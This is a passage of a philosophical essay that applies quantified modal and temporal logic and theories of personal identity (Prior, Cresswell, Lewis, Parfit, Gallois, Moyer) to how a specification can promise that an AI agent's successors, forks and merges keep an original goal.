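Cresswell lets ∀ cover things that do not exist. Bernard Linsky and Edward Zalta, and separately Timothy Williamson, hold that everything in the fixed domain exists necessarily, although much of it is not concrete. The temporal counterpart of this claim about possible worlds is *permanentism*, the view that everything always exists. Its denial is *temporaryism*. A permanentist would say that h already exists at t0 and becomes concrete at t1.

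This view is attractive because it keeps the simplest logic without talking about things that do not exist. Many philosophers are *actualists*, who hold that whatever there is actually exists. In a passage that Simchen quotes, Linsky and Zalta note that actualists find the Barcan formula hard to accept because it seems to require quantifying over merely possible things. If those things exist but are not concrete, actualists can quantify over them.

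Karen Bennett objected that the view relies on proxies, existing things that stand in for the missing ones. She compared it with Alvin Plantinga's theory, in which an individual essence exists whether or not the individual does. Popescu (2016), following a reply by Michael Nelson and Zalta, argues that the view needs no proxies. This seems right, because on their account the same object is non-concrete in some circumstances and concrete in others. Applied to software, this means that h itself exists at t0. A proxy would be a file with h's design that exists at t0, and that file does not become h when somebody runs it.

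Hayaki (2006), in *Contingent Objects and the Barcan Formula*, defends the ordinary use of "exists" and the view that many objects exist only contingently. Besides calling the ontology peculiar, she raises two formal difficulties, which she thinks trouble Linsky and Zalta more than Williamson:

- The analysis gives counter-intuitive or ad hoc results about essences. Suppose being human is essential to Socrates, meaning that he is human in all circumstances. If he also exists in circumstances where he is not concrete, he is presumably not human there. One can redefine "essential" as "true of him whenever he is concrete", but then one needs a reason for the new definition other than saving the theory.
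- It cannot accommodate abstract things that exist only contingently. A novel is a plausible example. It would not have existed if nobody had written it, but it doesn't become concrete when the author finishes it, so becoming concrete cannot explain how it came to exist.

The second difficulty matters for programs, at least if a program is an abstract thing like a novel. If E(x) means "x is concrete", then no program might satisfy it, and every promise of the form E(x) → K(x) would be vacuously true. Defining E(x) as "x is running" avoids this, whether or not novels are abstract. One could repair Hayaki's first difficulty by adding "whenever he is concrete", which has the same form as adding E(x) as a condition on K(x). This looks ad hoc in a theory of essences, but a specification needs the condition anyway.

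### What it takes for an agent to cease to exist

Zacker's *A Study in the Temporal Ontology of Tense Logic* (1996) considers the past formula that Prior discussed in 1957. In its "some" version, if there was something that was φ, then there is something that was φ. In *Genuine Becoming and the Barcan Formula* (2013), Boccardi uses the formula against *presentism*, the doctrine that only present things exist. Presentists hope to explain change and the passage of time by saying that things genuinely come into and go out of existence. Boccardi argues that they fail whether they accept the formula or reject it.

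Suppose presentists accept the Barcan formula for the past. Caesar existed, so there is now something, c, that used to be Caesar. But when c was Caesar, Caesar was going to cease to exist, so c was too. In that case c cannot exist now. The presentist might reply that c ceased to exist only *as* Caesar. But then one can equally say that Caesar still exists under another description, which presentists wanted to deny.

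If presentists reject the Barcan formula, "Caesar ceased to exist" becomes a comparison between two general facts: there was someone who fitted a certain description, and now there is no one who does. The second fact obtains only after Caesar has gone, so his ceasing to exist cannot consist in it. Boccardi concludes that presentism cannot explain the passage of time in this way. The argument does not show whether the Barcan formula is true.

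His example of a prophet in 44 BC applies more directly to successors. The prophet foretells that a person with certain characteristics will be alive in 2013, and such a person is. On the presentist view that rejects the formula, it makes no sense to ask whether this is the person the prophet meant, because in 44 BC there was no particular person to mean. If a promises at t0 to build an agent with the goal, its promise is general in the same way, since any suitable agent would fulfil it.

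### Which disagreements affect a proof about successors

To compare the positions, evaluate the auditor's statement and the operator's at t0 on each reading of ∀, with E(x) as "x is running".

| Reading of ∀ | What it covers at t0 | ∀x□(E(x) → K(x)) | □∀x(E(x) → K(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: what exists at the time | a | true | false |
| Substitutional, with a fixed stock of names | all six agents, if each has a name | false | false |
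| Cresswell: everything past, present or future | all six agents | false | false |
| Permanentist: everything, concrete yet or not | all six agents | false | false |

The last column is the same in every row. When □ comes before the quantifier and E(x) restricts it, the other members of the domain don't affect the result, as long as the domain at each time includes every agent running then. The operator's claim therefore has the same truth value whichever philosopher is right.

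The disagreement between Prior and Cresswell changes what one can infer from the auditor's statement. On Prior's reading, the auditor can establish the statement by examining a, but it implies nothing about h. Cresswell's reading makes the statement imply the operator's claim, but examining a is then not enough to establish it. It is unsafe to establish the statement on Prior's reading and then apply a rule that is valid only on Cresswell's. A proof tool with classical quantifier rules permits this if its users take ∀ to mean "every agent now running". Rönnedal (2015), in *Quantified temporal alethic-deontic logic*, describes systems that have constant domains, variable domains or both at once, and shows that each is sound and complete for its own models. A team that needs both ranges can therefore use two quantifiers with different symbols and state which rules apply to each.

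Permanentists and Cresswell disagree only about how to describe h at t0. Cresswell says that h does not exist yet, and permanentists say that it exists but is not concrete. As long as both use the same domain and the same predicate for running agents, each side can use every proof that the other accepts. Boccardi's dilemma does not change the formulas about running agents either. Presentism matters more for a requirement that names a future agent, such as "a has already approved h", because for a presentist the name h refers to nothing at t0. The general promise □∀x(S(x, a) → K(x)) avoids this problem because it names no future agent, but it does name a, which no longer exists from t1 onwards.

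## Choosing how the phrase "my successor" refers

A name for an agent that no longer exists raises fewer problems than a name for one that nobody has built yet. Godfrey-Smith (1977), following Aristotle and Peter Geach, points out that names carry no time reference, so we can keep using a name after its bearer is gone. He thinks the future is different, because future "individuals" arguably are not individuals at all.

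People still talk about "my successor" before they have one, and there are three ways to formalize the phrase. In the history with one fork and one merge, let S(x, a) mean that x runs from a's state, directly or through other agents. Then b, c, d and e are successors of a, but h is not.

- A *rigid name*. At t0, a introduces n as a name for the first agent that will run from its updated state. That agent is b, and n stands for b at every time. The promise is □(E(n) → K(n)).
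- A *description*. Let v be short for "my current version". It picks out a at t0, b at t1 and e from t3 onwards. At t2 both c and d fit the description, so it picks out nothing. The promise is that v will be K.
- A *bound variable*. The promise is □∀x(S(x, a) → K(x)), which requires neither a name for a future agent nor a unique successor.

The promise with the name is true at t0, because b is K for as long as it exists. The promise with the variable is false, because d is a successor but is not K. The promise with the description can be true or false, depending on how one writes the formula.

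### Whether to evaluate the description now or later

"My current version will keep the goal" may concern the version running today, or whichever version is running at each later time. The formula □K(v) does not distinguish these readings. Fitting (1998), in *On Quantified Modal Logic*, blames the notation of classical logic, which has no means of marking when a term gets its reference. His remedy is *predicate abstraction*, which Robert Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason introduced into modal logic in 1968. The expression ⟨λx.φ(x)⟩ stands for the property of being an x such that φ(x), and one then applies this property to a term:

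- ⟨λx.□K(x)⟩(v): find what v picks out now, then check that thing at all later times.
- □⟨λx.K(x)⟩(v): go to each later time, then check what v picks out there.

If v picks out something at t, then ⟨λx.φ(x)⟩(v) is true at t exactly when φ is true of that thing at t. If v picks out nothing at t, the formula is false, whatever φ is. The thing v picks out need not exist at t. For example, "the first president of the United States" still picks out George Washington, although he is dead.

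Fitting also defines a predicate, written here as R(v), that is true whenever v refers to something. It abbreviates ⟨λx.x = x⟩(v). The table uses R(v) in a third formula. It also adds E(x) to the reading about today's version, so that the truth of that reading doesn't depend on whether K(a) is true after a no longer exists.

| What must be K | Formula | t0 | t1 | t2 | t3 and ever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
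| Today's version, while it exists | ⟨λx.□(E(x) → K(x))⟩(v) | true | true | false | true |
| The version at each time | □⟨λx.K(x)⟩(v) | false | false | false | true |
| The version at each time when there is just one | □(R(v) → ⟨λx.K(x)⟩(v)) | true | true | true | true |

The promise about today's version is weak because at t0 it concerns only a, which could replace itself with anything. Requiring the version at each time to be K is stricter, but at t0 the formula is false only because v refers to nothing at t2, so it would still be false if c and d both had the goal. Adding R(v) fixes this but creates a worse problem, because the formula no longer covers t2, the only time at which a successor of a lacks the goal.

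The position of "not" matters too, as Bertrand Russell noticed with "the King of France is not bald". At t2, v has no reference, so no property applies to it. This makes ⟨λx.¬K(x)⟩(v) false and ¬⟨λx.K(x)⟩(v) true. An alarm set to sound when the first formula is true stays off during the fork, while one set to the second sounds.

None of this arises for a rigid term. A term c is rigid from now on if

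⟨λx.□⟨λy.x = y⟩(c)⟩(c)

is true, which means that whatever c picks out now, it will pick out at every later time. Fitting proves that the "now" reading then implies the "later" reading, and leaves the converse as an exercise. He compares a rigid term to a variable that a programmer declares as `const` in C++ or `final` in Java.

Some claims need both readings in one formula. Fitting's example is the instruction c := c + 1, after which the new value of c is one more than the old value. With □ for "after the instruction has run", this is ⟨λx.□⟨λy.y = x + 1⟩(c)⟩(c). The same pattern gives "my next version will be a successor of my current one":

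⟨λx.○⟨λy.S(y, x)⟩(v)⟩(v)

This is true at t0, because b runs from a's state, and false at t1, because v picks out nothing at t2.

### Using "the agent" as a name for a path

A description such as v corresponds to a function that gives at most one thing for each time. Rudolf Carnap called such functions *individual concepts*. Some predicates seem to apply to the function rather than to its value at one time. For example, if the temperature is ninety and the temperature is rising, it does not follow that ninety is rising.

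Belnap and Müller (2013), in *CIFOL*, represent ordinary things by such functions. The values are then stages, and "the agent" can name a whole path, such as a, b, c, e and so on. (Strictly, h and e would each need a new letter at every time.) Belnap and Müller see no use for rigid terms here. If a thing changes by having different stages, a term with the same value at every time would represent it as never changing.

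Not every function corresponds to a real thing that persists over time. In one of their examples, a brown stallion called Andy is in a paddock, and an hour later a grey mare called Daisy is there instead. "The occupant of the paddock" changes from male to female, although no horse has changed sex. In the history with one fork and one merge, there are 1 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways to choose one existing agent at each time from t0 to t3. Only two, a–b–c–e and a–b–d–e, follow the succession. The other ten switch to h at some point.

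These extra paths cause trouble when the quantifiers range over all functions. Belnap and Müller note that □∃xφ(x) → ∃x□φ(x) is then valid for any φ that depends only on the value at the time of evaluation. If something is φ at each time, choosing one such thing for each time gives a function that is always φ. Suppose an agent with the goal shuts down just as a stranger starts an unrelated program with the same goal. "Some agent will always have the goal" would be true, although neither program has it throughout.

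Anil Gupta's remedy, in *The Logic of Common Nouns*, is to attach a noun to every quantifier, as in "for every horse x". A *sortal* noun such as "horse" determines both what counts as a horse and what counts as the same horse later. An adjective such as "white" does only the former. Belnap and Müller, developing work by the physicist Aldo Bressan, keep one kind of predicate and define a sortal by two conditions:

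- *Constancy*: a function that falls under the sortal at one time falls under it at all times.
- *Separation*: if two functions under the sortal pick out the same existing thing at one time, they agree at all times.

They test this on two horses, Andy and Jack, that are both in the north paddock during the first hour and the south paddock during the second. One function that fits this description is the one whose value is Jack in the first hour and Andy in the second. Adding the condition "is a horse" leaves only Andy and Jack.

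Belnap and Müller acknowledge that the two conditions cannot identify the real paths by themselves. A made-up noun that applies only to the path a–h–c–h, continuing with h, satisfies both. We know from biology, not logic, that one frog continues from spawn through tadpole to adult, and somebody has to supply a comparable account for agents. Separation also rules out counting both a–b–c–e and a–b–d–e as agents, since they share a and part at t2, so forks require a decision about identity.

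Other logicians build the restriction into the logic. Thomason requires variables to stand for constant functions, and John Bacon adds a single predicate for functions that follow one thing. Belnap and Müller object that a single predicate permits only one way of tracing things. Software seems to need several ways, because an upgrade may end a process while the program continues.

### What a designer can promise before the successor exists

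Introducing n at t0 assumed that a can name b before b exists. Prior would have rejected this. *Time and Thisness* (Adams 1986) quotes a 1960 article in which Prior says that before Julius Caesar existed, it was possible that his parents would have a child with all his qualities, but that the possibilities did not include Caesar himself coming into existence.

Prior imagines a prophet who foretells two people, one called "Caesar" who will be murdered and one called "Antony" who will dally with Cleopatra. The prophet then wonders whether the second person might instead be Caesar and the first Antony. Prior calls this a "spurious switch", because his prophet, like Boccardi's, has no particular people in mind to exchange. Similarly, if agent a predicted at t0 that it would have two copies and that one would lose the goal, adding "But perhaps it will be the other copy" would not change the prediction.

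Adams agrees with Prior's conclusion but thinks this argument for it is weak. The prophet might be unable to talk about Caesar in particular only because Caesar could not yet have any causal influence on his words, so facts about Caesar might exist all the same. Adams prefers to argue from his own birth in 1937. Everything that existed in 1935 could have existed even if he had never been born. But a *singular proposition* about him, one that concerns him directly and not just whoever fits some description, could not have existed without him. So there was no such proposition in 1935.

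The argument depends on the future being open, and Adams expects it to appeal mainly to people who think that earlier events do not determine who comes into existence. The argument may be less convincing for a program whose code and inputs determine every upgrade. It also assumes that there are singular propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* explains that, on the standard interpretation of Gottlob Frege, there are none, even about people alive now.

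Introducing a name may not be enough for a to solve the problem. David Kaplan introduced "Newman 1" as a name for the first child born in the twenty-first century. Keith Donnellan replied that it would be outrageous to tell that child, years later, "I knew before your birth that you would be the first." In his view, the name refers to the child but does not enable us to know or assert anything about the child in advance.

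Adams considers four accounts of the name without choosing between them. One treats it as a variable bound by an unspoken quantifier. If F(x) means "x is the first agent to run from a's updated state", the promise about n becomes

◇∃x(F(x) ∧ □(E(x) → K(x)))

This promise is general. On Prior's view, a designer can promise that every successor will have the goal, or that at least one will, but cannot promise anything about b in particular. This limit matters little for safety, because a promise about every successor applies to b as soon as b exists.

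Philosophers who accept a fixed domain can grant Prior part of this. Cresswell allows that, if reference requires a causal connection, nobody can refer to a particular thing that does not exist. But he thinks "There might have been more things than there are" requires a quantifier over things that do not exist, even though it refers to no particular one. Christopher Menzel explains that an existence predicate lets such philosophers call a thing contingent if it does not exist necessarily. They can likewise say that h begins to exist at t1 because E(h) is false at t0 and true at t1. This answers Prior's puzzle that before a thing existed there was no "it" to begin existing, but only for those who accept that h is in the domain at t0.

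They can also explain the prophet's mistake. In the reply Adams constructs for them, "the second of the people I mentioned" refers to whoever actually fits the second description, so it makes no sense to wonder whether that person will fit the first one instead, although he could have fit it.

A fixed domain contains more distinctions than the prophet could draw. If two objects in Platzer's supply are unused at t0 and differ in no other way, swapping their roles throughout the later history gives a formally different model. But every formula that names neither object keeps its truth value. A specification can therefore use a fixed domain and still be consistent with Prior's view, provided it doesn't name unused objects.

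### What a name leaves out of "my"

The formula □∀x(S(x, a) → K(x)) replaces the speaker's "my" with a. Adams, adapting an example by John Perry, imagines that he has amnesia and reads a biography of himself without realizing it is about him. He learns that Robert Merrihew Adams was born in Philadelphia, but not that he himself was. An agent restored from a backup could likewise accept that every successor of a must have the goal, but not know that it is itself a. It would then have no reason to apply the requirement to the agents it builds.

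Copying creates another difference. On each occasion "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so an agent that inherits the sentence "Every successor of mine will have the goal" makes a promise about its own successors. To keep this feature, one has to evaluate the sentence relative to a speaker s as well as a time:

□∀x(S(x, s) → K(x))

At t2 this is true for both c and d, because the only successor of either is e, which is K. So d can truthfully make the promise even though d itself lacks the goal. If a replaces s, the sentence is false at t2 whichever agent says it, because d is a successor of a.

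The "my" in "my goal" raises the same issue. K stands for the first agent's goal, but when d says "My successors will keep my goal", "my goal" means d's own goal. d's claim is therefore false if e has only the first agent's goal.

A specification can require every agent's successors to have the original goal by quantifying over speakers, as in □∀s□∀x(S(x, s) → K(x)). An agent that accepts this formula still needs to know which s it is to tell which successors are its own.

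## Choosing an account of identity for agents that fork or merge

"I will keep my goal" sounds like a claim about one agent, the speaker, at later times. Suppose b makes this claim at t1 in the history with one fork and one merge. At t2, two agents, c and d, are running from b's state, and only c has the goal. Whether b's claim was true depends on whether b is identical to c, to d, or to neither.

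### Why b cannot be identical with both

Taken separately, c and d each have a good claim to be b. If only c had started up at t2, most people would say that b was still running, and the same goes for d. So suppose that both claims are correct:

1. b is identical with c.
2. b is identical with d.
3. If b is identical with both, then c is identical with d, because identity is symmetric and transitive.
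4. If c is identical with d, then they have all their properties in common. This is Leibniz's law.

It follows that c has the goal at t2 if and only if d has it, which is false.

The merge leads to the same contradiction. If we replace the first two premises with "c is identical with e" and "d is identical with e", the other two again imply that c and d are alike at t2.

*The Paradox of Fission* (Moyer 2007) sets out which claim various philosophers give up in response to forks. The table covers the main accounts and extends them to merges.

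| Account | What it rejects for the fork | What it rejects for the merge |
|---|---|---|
| No-branching rule | b is c; b is d | c is e; d is e |
| Closest continuer | b is d, if c is closer to b | d is e, if c is closer to e |
| Overlapping persons (Lewis) | "b" names just one agent | "e" names just one agent |
| Branching persons (Moyer) | being the same agent at a time is identity | the same |
| Occasional identity (Gallois) | agents identical at t1 are still identical at t2 | agents identical at t3 were already identical at t2 |
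| Parfit | b is c; b is d; and identity is what matters | c is e; d is e; and identity is what matters |

Moyer also mentions Douglas Ehring, who holds that the two resulting people are one person. If the same is true of the fork, a single agent would have the goal in one place and lack it in another. Mark Johnston thinks there is no fact of the matter, because our concept of a person does not apply to such cases.

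### When at most one branch is the original

Under the no-branching rule, b survives as a later agent only if no other agent has an equal claim to be b. So b ceases to exist at the fork, and two new agents begin. This respects the logic of identity, but it makes b's survival depend on something that happens elsewhere. Baber (2015), in *Occasional Identity or Occasional Reference?*, imagines an amoeba that loses half its cytoplasm, grows back to its normal size and ends up on a microscope slide. Intuitively, it has survived. If the lost half also develops into an amoeba, the one on the slide has exactly the same history as in the first case, but the rule now implies that it is a new individual.

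With software this would happen constantly. If c starts on one server, whether b has survived as c would depend on whether somebody has also started d on another, even if c and d never interact, so an operator could end b's existence by making an extra copy.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory allows b to survive a fork if one of the resulting agents is closer to it than the other. A tie has the same result as the no-branching rule. The objection applies here too, because deleting c before it starts would make d the closest continuer and therefore identical to b. A defender can reply that some statuses do depend on other things, just as which copy of a database is primary depends on what the other copies are doing. That is a sensible way to assign a role, but it seems a less plausible way to determine whether something still exists.

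Goal preservation raises a further problem. If having the same goal counts towards closeness, c may be the closest continuer because d has lost the goal. The promise "I will keep my goal" would then be easy to fulfil, since a copy that lost the goal would usually not count as the agent that made the promise.

Roderick Chisholm held that when a person splits in two, the original person survives as one of the two, although we do not know which. In *Causation and memory theories of personal identity*, Pruss (2018) discusses the same idea for merges as one of four options: (1) one of the merging people continues, (2) there was only one person all along, wholly present in two places, (3) there was only one person all along, half in each place, or (4) the merge ends the earlier person's life and a new person begins. Pruss objects that the first option requires a fact about identity deeper than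 the facts about memories, brains and bodies. A believer in souls can accept such a fact, but it is hard to see what it could be for two copies of a program.

### Overlapping persons and how to count them

David Lewis keeps both survival and transitivity by holding that the original was more than one person. On his view, a person is a *maximal* collection of stages that are all *I-related* to each other. Two stages are I-related if they belong to the same person, and a collection is maximal if no stage outside it is I-related to every stage in it.

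If an upgrade or a copy continues the agent it came from, the history contains two such collections besides h:

- p, with the stages a, b, c, e;
- q, with the stages a, b, d, e.

The stages of c and d are not I-related, so no agent contains both. The agents p and q share their stages at t0 and t1, separate at t2, and share stages again from t3. Moyer compares this kind of overlap to two highways that share a stretch of road before they diverge. If "b" names p, then b is identical with c, and if it names q, then b is identical with d. The argument from transitivity works only if both identities are true on a single reading of "b".

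But only one agent seems to be running at t0. Lewis replies that we often count by *identity at a time*, where two things are identical at t if they share a stage at t. If someone asks how many people entered a duplication centre yesterday, the natural answer is one, because the two people who left were identical when they entered. Counted this way, p and q are one agent at t0, although strictly speaking they are two.

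Moyer gives some evidence that people do count in this way. If a sculptor makes a statue today from a week-old lump of clay and puts it on the mantelpiece, people say there is one object there, even though the clay is older than the statue. Theodore Sider objects that counting by identity is part of what "counting" means. Moyer answers that when we say one thing cannot differ from itself, we usually mean it cannot differ from itself at the time in question.

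Some counts cover more than one time. "Exactly three people have climbed the south face of Lhotse" can be true even if the three never lived at the same time. Moyer suggests using the time at which each person climbed. Context must also supply the times for a comparison such as "Lincoln was taller than Socrates", so the problem is not limited to counting. A designer who promises to create "at most ten agents" in a year would still have to say how to count copies that later merge.

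Overlapping persons also change the result of the audit in the Barcan example. The auditor's statement, ∀x□(E(x) → K(x)), was true at t0 when we treated a as a separate agent that existed only then. With overlapping persons, p and q are both in the domain at t0, and q lacks the goal at t2, so d's failure makes the statement false at t0, before anybody has made d. The statement still does not cover h, which shares no stage with a. The auditor can no longer establish the statement by examining the agent in front of her, because nothing about that agent at t0 distinguishes p from q.

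All this assumes that stages exist. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, a stage is a physical object that does much of what a person does, but only briefly. Lewis argues that such an object could appear from nowhere and vanish, and that another could immediately follow it and match it exactly. A whole world could consist of such successions and have the same local qualities and causal relations as ours. He thinks nothing would then distinguish that world from ours, so ours contains stages too. Someone who thinks there is more to a world than local qualities and causal relations can reject the argument. Stages of programs are less controversial, since engineers already treat one step of a running process as an object they can inspect.

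### Parfit and Lewis on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit instead concludes from forks that psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity, are what matter in survival. Lewis calls this relation the *R-relation*. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity is an overlapping chain of sufficiently strong links. Before a division, the original person is R-related to both resulting people, so the R-relation cannot be identity, yet it contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.

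Lewis tried to show that identity and the R-relation can both be what matters. The R-relation holds between stages, so he compared it with the I-relation rather than identity, because the I-relation also holds between stages. If stages are R-related exactly when they are I-related, there is no conflict.

Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, objects that this brings in the wrong person. To adapt his example, suppose an operator deletes d soon after the fork, while c runs for years and never merges. The shared stage b is R-related to the later stages of c, but these are stages of p and not of q. So q has what matters in survival if that is the R-relation, but not if it is identity, because q has been deleted. For the two to agree about q, every stage R-related to a stage of q would have to be a stage of q itself, and not just belong to *some* agent in common with it.

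Lewis replies that q could not have had a desire for its own survival alone. The stage b does the thinking for both p and q, so it cannot want one thing on behalf of p and another on behalf of q. The nearest available desire is plural, and it comes in two versions:

- the weak desire: let at least one of us survive;
- the strong desire: let all of us survive.

The weak desire is satisfied if c runs for years, and p and q both had it. Lewis gives two reasons for thinking the weak desire is the important one. The first is that if q has the strong desire, then so does p, and it is unsatisfied for both, although p clearly has what matters in survival. The second involves a kind of insurance from a book by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. This satisfies only the weak desire, because the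 person who dies after the recording does not come back. Anyone who would be content with the insurance, apart from worries about the new body, mainly has the weak desire.

An agent restored from a backup is in the same position. But Lewis's argument about survival does not carry over to goals, because someone who has to deal with d gains nothing from the fact that c still has the goal.

People who do not expect to divide seem to have a simpler desire, "let me survive". Lewis says that in their case "me" is like a description that fits two things, so the desire cannot be satisfied. He concludes that they must also have the weak plural desire, without ever having thought of it. Moyer finds this extravagant, because by the same reasoning we would have a second, plural version of every belief and desire about a particular person.

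Parfit also objects to overlapping persons on the grounds that the original is just like any ordinary person before the division, and Lewis counts two people only because of what will happen later. Parfit compares this with claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. He had considered other descriptions, such as one person with two bodies and a divided mind, or a person composed of two people as the Pope's crown is composed of three crowns. These do not help either. For example, if c and d are stages of one person, then stages of the same person need not be R-related.

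Moyer objects to Parfit that it cannot be rational for people to value someone else writing their book or raising their children as much as doing it themselves. Parfit admits that the idea that identity matters is compelling, but he thinks it is mistaken. He adds that identity is all or nothing, whereas connectedness comes in degrees even in ordinary lives, because we share fewer memories and plans with our distant future selves than with our near ones. Likewise, an agent that has had a hundred small upgrades may be continuous with its first version but have hardly any direct connections with it.

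For a promise about goals, Parfit's position has the advantage that the truth of K(c) does not depend on whether c is b. The identity question can remain open as long as something else determines which later agents the promise covers.

### Branching persons

Moyer accepts Lewis's distinction between identity and identity at a time but adds a third person, who has both futures. We refer to a person through some stage, and Moyer takes the person to be the sum of all stages I-related to it. Unlike Lewis, he does not require these stages to be I-related to each other. Referring through b at t1 picks out an agent with the stages a, b, c, d and e. Referring through c at t2 picks out an agent without d, and referring through d picks out one without c.

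So b, c and d are three different agents that share stages. At t1 each of them is the same agent as the others in the everyday sense, which requires only a shared stage. The argument from transitivity fails because this relation is not identity.

A branching agent can have two stages at once, and a statement about its future is true if it holds of at least one of its stages at the time in question. If b's stages at t2 are c, which has the goal, and d, which lacks it, then at t1 it is true that b will have the goal at t2 and also true that b will lack it at t2. But it is false that b will both have and lack the goal at t2, because no single stage does both.

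One objection is that this makes a familiar inference invalid, the one from "b will have the goal at t2 and d will not" to "b and d are not the same agent". On Moyer's account, the premises are true at t1 but the conclusion is false. He replies that the inference seems valid only because people never actually divide. This reply is less convincing for software, where copying is routine and engineers rely on such inferences to tell processes apart.

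Moyer thinks that the solution depends on the meanings of "same", "one" and "will", not on temporal parts. One could accept his rules for these words and still reject stages.

### Occasional identity

According to André Gallois, c and d are identical at t1 and distinct at t2. He means strict identity, whereas Lewis means the sharing of a stage. Schwarz explains in *Gallois on occasional identity* that Gallois treats identity like height, which a thing has only relative to a time. At t1 both c and d are identical with b, so, by transitivity, they are identical with each other at t1, but it doesn't follow that they are identical at t2. In the merge, the two become identical again at t3, when both are e.

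*The products of fission, fusion, and teletransportation* (2013) distinguishes two versions of this view. In the first, a fork creates objects that would not otherwise have existed, while in the second it only separates objects that were identical before. The paper recommends the first version for certain cases of teletransportation, although the second requires fewer objects.

The next table counts the agents in the history, including h.

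| Method of counting | t0 | t1 | t2 | t3 and ever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping persons, by identity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Overlapping persons, by identity at the time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Occasional identity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows agree, but Lewis gets the ordinary numbers by counting with a weaker relation than identity, while Gallois counts by identity itself. The count can also depend on when one makes it. In Baber's example, an observer says on Monday that there is one person in Room 100. On Tuesday, after a duplication, the observer meets two people who say they were in the room on Monday, and believes them both. A philosopher objects that the observer holds both that exactly one person was there on Monday and that two were. On Gallois's account the observer is right on both days, because a claim about Monday can be true when made on one day and false when made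 on another.

#### The test of Leibniz's law

At t1, c has the property of keeping the goal at t2. Since d is identical with c at t1, Leibniz's law implies that d also has this property at t1. Yet at t2, d does not have the goal. Gallois accepts all of this and concludes that things can change their time-indexed properties. "At t1, at t2, K(d)" is true and "at t2, K(d)" is false. He explains the difference with a principle about nested times:

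at t1, at t2, φ(x) ↔ ∃y(at t1, x = y ∧ at t2, φ(y))

From the standpoint of t1, d is K at t2 if something identical with d at t1 is K at t2. This condition is met because c is identical with d at t1 and is K at t2. If we replace φ with ¬K, the principle also makes it true at t1 that d lacks the goal at t2. Both results hold for c as well.

As a result, the principle ◇⁻□φ(x) → φ(x), which the derivation of the Barcan formula used, fails for d at t2. At t1 it was true of d that it would have the goal at every later time, because c and then e have it. But d does not have the goal at t2. A log entry that correctly described d's future when somebody wrote it can therefore be wrong about d when that time comes.

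Sider and Achille Varzi both criticize this loss of standard temporal logic. Schwarz thinks the criticism is unfair, particularly from Sider, whose own theory replaces identity over time with a counterpart relation and has much the same consequences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* presents a related argument that uses necessity. Applied to the fork, it begins with the claim that c is necessarily identical with c. If d is ever identical with c, then d is at that time necessarily identical with c, so they cannot be distinct at any time. To avoid this conclusion, Gallois has to allow that identity can be contingent as well as temporary.

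Schwarz's own objection is that Gallois's relation may not be identity. In the principle about nested times, ∃y ranges over c and d as two things, although there is supposed to be only one at t1. If ∃y ranged only over the things that exist at t1, counted as they are at t1, y would have a single value, and we couldn't explain why that value is both K and not K at t2. Gallois also says that a name for the amoeba before its division is incomplete until we specify which amoeba we mean, which would be strange if there were only one. Schwarz concludes that c and d are timelessly distinct and merely coincide at t1, which brings the view close to Lewis's.

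The philosopher Donald Baxter argues that a thing identical with itself at one time can be distinct from itself at another, and that Leibniz's law does not define identity. Baber instead treats identity as permanent. In her account, names refer to stages, and which stages a name can refer to depends on the time from which one speaks.

#### Forks and merges at the same moment

Bader's *The non-transitivity of the contingent and occasional identity relations* describes a case where transitivity fails even at a single time. Two people enter a teletransporter that transports brain halves, and it malfunctions. One half of each brain goes into a separate body, and the other two halves end up together in a third.

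For agents, let r and s fork at the same moment. One copy of r becomes r′, one copy of s becomes s′, and the other two copies combine into m without running separately first. Before the fork:

- r′ is identical with m, because both are r;
- m is identical with s′, because both are s;
- r′ is not identical with s′, because r and s are different agents.

Gallois himself insists that identity must be transitive, so on his own terms the relation is not identity.

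Bader's case depends on the forking and merging happening at the same time. Suppose instead that the two copies that combine first run separately for one step. When they merge, m is identical with both of them. Gallois allows m to have been r only if everything identical with m at the merge was identical with r before the fork. The copy of s was not, so m was not r, and for the same reason m was not s. In the history with one fork and one merge, c and d also run separately before they merge, so this objection does not arise. But in a model with discrete times, whether the separate copies appear may depend on the modeller, and describing a procedure in one step instead of two can turn a harmless case into Bader's.

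Bader considers making identity relative to a kind of thing, so that m might be the same *program* as r′ but the same *process* as s′. Transitivity would then not apply across kinds. This works only if the kinds differ, so it does not help if m has an equal claim to be the same agent as both. De Araujo has since defended a response to Bader on Gallois's behalf.

### What b can say about its future

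Suppose b knows at t1 that it is about to fork and considers the sentences "I will have the goal at t2" and "I will lack the goal at t2". An agent can lack the goal only if it exists.

| Account | "I will have the goal at t2" | "I will lack the goal at t2" |
|---|---|---|
| No-branching rule, or Parfit | false, because b is gone | false, because b is gone |
| Closest continuer, if c is closer | true | false |
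| Overlapping persons | true of p, false of q | false of p, true of q |
| Branching persons | true | true |
| Occasional identity, with the principle about nested times | true | true |

On Parfit's view, b can still say that it will survive as c and as d, if "survive" no longer implies identity, as Uzquiano puts it in *What Matters in Survival*. On Lewis's view, "I" does not pick out either p or q, so b should use the plural. "At least one of us will have the goal" is then true, and "all of us will have the goal" is false.

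Gallois's account needs a qualification because he treats a name for the agent before the fork as a description. If "I" works like "the agent that was running at t1" and we evaluate it at t2, no single agent fits the description, so both sentences are false.

An objection by Ernest Sosa applies to the two "true" entries for branching persons. If b believes both sentences, and also that nobody both has and lacks the goal at the same time, it seems able to infer that it will *not* have the goal. Moyer replies that "I will not have the goal" can mean either that some branch will lack the goal, which is true, or that no branch will have it, which is false. Only the second reading contradicts "I will have the goal", and b's beliefs do not imply it.

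So on Moyer's account, and on Gallois's if one uses the principle about nested times, b can sincerely and truthfully tell an operator that it will have the goal at t2, although the operator will then have to deal with d. To find out about d, the operator has to ask whether b will lack the goal on any branch. The problem disappears at t3 on both accounts, and on Lewis's, because p and q share the stage e, which has the goal.

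## Replacing identity with a counterpart relation

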